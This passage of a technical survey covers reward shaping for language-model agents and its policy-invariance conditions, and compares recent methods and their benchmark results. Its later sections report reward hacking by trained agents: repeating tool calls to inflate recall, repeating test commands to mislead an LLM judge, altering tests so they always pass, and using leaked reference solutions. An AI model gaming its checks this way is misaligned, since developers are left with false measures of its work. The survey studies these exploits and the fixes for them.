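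The next experiments varied how much later progress counted towards the current action. At a weight of 1, the progress rewards added up to the final reward plus a constant. Between weights of 0.5 and 0.7, the agents changed from resembling the one-step rule to resembling the best policy. But the reward itself still favoured a wrong action in some test situations until the weight was between 0.90 and 0.95. A small pretrained language model showed the same contrast between final and one-step rewards. The progress scores came from hand-written formulas, so the results don't show how much error a learned score can contain.

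### Experiments with turn-level rewards

A correct potential-based bonus may have no effect on a language agent. A common training algorithm, GRPO, samples several runs of the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If it scores each run by its undiscounted total, the bonus adds the same −Φ(h₀) to every run, where h₀ is the starting history, and subtracting the average removes it. The bonus can help only if the algorithm assigns credit to each turn separately.

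One way to do this is to credit each turn with all the reward from that turn onwards. If the only task reward, R, comes at the end, the credit is R − Φ(h), where Φ(h) is the progress score before the turn. This method preserves the cancellation, but most published methods use the score differently.

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give each token a bonus based on how probable it is under the model when the model is given advice about the task. They subtract the turn's average, so the bonuses within each turn sum to zero and an extra turn earns nothing. Summing the bonuses over the whole run would cancel them out, so a separate part of the algorithm uses them to adjust the strength of each token's update. The bonuses can be written as differences of potentials, but Zhang and colleagues point out that policy invariance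 would require a fixed potential.

Other methods reward information gain, the rise in a model's estimated probability of the correct answer. In *A²TGPO* (2026), each turn before the last earns this rise, and the last turn earns the outcome reward. If two searches raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.3 and then to 0.6, they earn 0.2 and 0.3. Repeating a useless search, which leaves the probability at 0.6, earns nothing. However, the method doesn't deduct the accumulated 0.5 at the end, so the bonus doesn't meet the condition for policy invariance.

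*CIGPO* (2026) instead uses the log-probability under a model that stays fixed during training. The first two searches would then earn ln 6, or about 1.8 before any rescaling, while the final answer can earn at most 1. In *TIPS*, Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026) also reward increases in a teacher model's log-likelihood. They describe their bonus as potential-based and policy-invariant, which requires the last turn to cancel the potential built up in earlier turns.

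In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a pretrained model to score progress, without training it for this purpose. For each task, they prepared a list of milestones from the task description and one successful run, then used the model to identify which milestone an agent had reached. The model was correct in 87% of test cases in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and 70% in ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory.

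Zhao and colleagues' bonus is a difference of potentials, but it breaks two of the three conditions. The potential at the end isn't 0, and they deliberately sum the bonuses with a smaller discount factor than the one in the formula. Suppose the formula uses a factor of 1 and the sum uses 0.5. A turn that raises the score by 0.2, followed by one that lowers it by the same amount, is then worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 instead of 0. They accept this because they want the return to depend on how progress unfolds, and they state that the bonus is not policy-invariant.

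The method had a higher success rate than GRPO in all six comparisons, by 5.1 percentage points on average, so a score that is often wrong can still be useful. But the method also assigned credit to each turn separately, while GRPO assigned a single credit to the whole run, and this difference may explain part of the gain.

Zheng and colleagues' results show how large that part could be. On ALFWorld, GRPO reached 72.8% with a small model. Comparing actions taken from the same outside state raised this to 89.7%, without any potentials. Their full method also gives each state a potential equal to the average outcome of all sampled visits to it. A good move in a failed run can then receive credit if other runs succeeded after reaching the state it led to.

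Adding this signal at full strength lowered success on familiar tasks to 87.6%. Success rose to 93.0% when the signal had less weight on tasks that the agent already solved often. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the potentials can be noisy when few runs visit a state or succeed.

They also rescale the differences separately in each state, so the differences no longer cancel over a lap. Suppose moves from state A change the potential by 0.1 or −0.1, and moves from state B change it by −0.1 or −0.3. Going from A to B and back changes it by 0.1 and then −0.1. Each move is better than the average for its state, so the signal reinforces both. They do not claim policy invariance.

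*RewardFlow* (2026) comes closest to the graph methods for small environments. It joins the sampled runs of a task into a graph of states and gives each state a potential that falls with its distance from an observed success. In one ALFWorld comparison, it improved success by 4.2 percentage points over GiGPO, which combines GRPO's whole-run credit with comparisons between actions from the same state. *IG-Search* (2026) uses information gain to adjust the updates to search-query tokens. It changes these updates directly instead of adding to the return, so it is not a potential-based bonus.

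| Signal for each turn | Test | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone score | ALFWorld, 7B model | 68.7% (GRPO) | 72.1% |
| Milestone score | ScienceWorld, 7B model | 66.4% (GRPO) | 74.7% |
| Average outcome from each state | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks, 7B model | 92.2% (GiGPO) | 90.8% |
| Average outcome from each state | WebShop, a simulated shop, 7B model | 77.6% (GiGPO) | 79.1% |
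| Information gain per search | Seven question-answering benchmarks, 3B model | 42.1% (GiGPO) | 43.0% |

The gains are mostly modest, and the signal based on average outcomes did worse on unfamiliar tasks.

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several turn-level rewards, none of them potential-based, for agents that talk to simulated users. Training often collapsed when they used the environment's raw reward for each turn. Another scheme mapped rewards between 0 and 1 to values between 0.5 and 1, so a turn without progress received 0.5. The algorithm compares this value with the average score of whole runs. If that average is 0.3, even a repeated question counts as better than average. Qian and colleagues found that how the whole run was scored mattered more than the differences between turns.

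### Agents trained into repeated calls

In the clearest documented case, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained a 7B model to answer chemistry questions by calling tools, such as one that looks up a compound's molecular weight. One version of the reward was recall, the share of a reference solution's calls that the agent also made. After 100 training steps with this reward, the agent averaged 18.33 calls per question, compared with 3.15 in the reference solutions. About half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used, and in 97% of episodes it used up its budget without answering.

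The reward did not penalize extra calls, and calling a tool again with different arguments might match another call in the reference solution. It also did not penalize failing to answer, since it depended only on the calls. Recall doesn't rise when the agent makes the same call twice, so this was not a positive reward cycle, and a search for such cycles would have missed the problem.

Replacing recall with the F1 score, which also penalises unnecessary calls, solved the problem. The agent then made 3.06 calls per question, repeated a tool in only 1.1% of them, and never ran out of calls before answering.

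Agents can also repeat calls to satisfy a judge. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a reward for repeatedly fixing a program and trying again, with a language model judging whether the agent has done so. An agent can mislead the judge by running the same test command several times. The remedy was to add automatic checks for consecutive repetition, commands that do nothing and similar patterns. Each step scores −1 if it fails a check and 0 otherwise, so the agent can't accumulate reward from the checks.

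*OpenReward* (2025), which trains a model to judge long answers with the help of tools, rewards tool use only if the final judgement is correct. The model searched too much when tool use was rewarded without this condition, and too little when only the final judgement was rewarded. The condition removes the incentive to search instead of judging correctly, but it wouldn't by itself stop a model from adding unnecessary tool calls to a run that ends in a correct judgement.

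### Exploits that are not loops

Many exploits by current agents consist of a single act against the grader. In the coding example, an agent might alter the third test so that it always passes and then submit, which takes two turns and repeats nothing. If the grader accepts the altered test, the agent earns the full 10, along with the same bonus for the change in passing tests that an honest agent would get. Policy-invariant shaping preserves the incentive for this exploit, as it would have preserved the incentive to circle in the boat race.

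*Maco-RL* (2026) presents a method for training agents on several kinds of task at once and reports that models used reference solutions left accessible in the environment. In one early run, they did so in about 12% of all attempts at one set of coding tasks and in 43% of the attempts that earned a positive reward. The developers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files against changes.

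*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models released in 2024 and 2025 on tasks that offered shortcuts alongside an honest solution. Each model's share of runs with an exploit ranged from none to about one in seven. The exploits included using answers left near the task, tampering with the evaluation and skipping required steps. Thaman detected them by recording which files each agent read and changed, and by recomputing the results where the agent had no access. Changes to the environment, such as restricting what agents could access, removed most of the exploits without making the agents less successful at the tasks.
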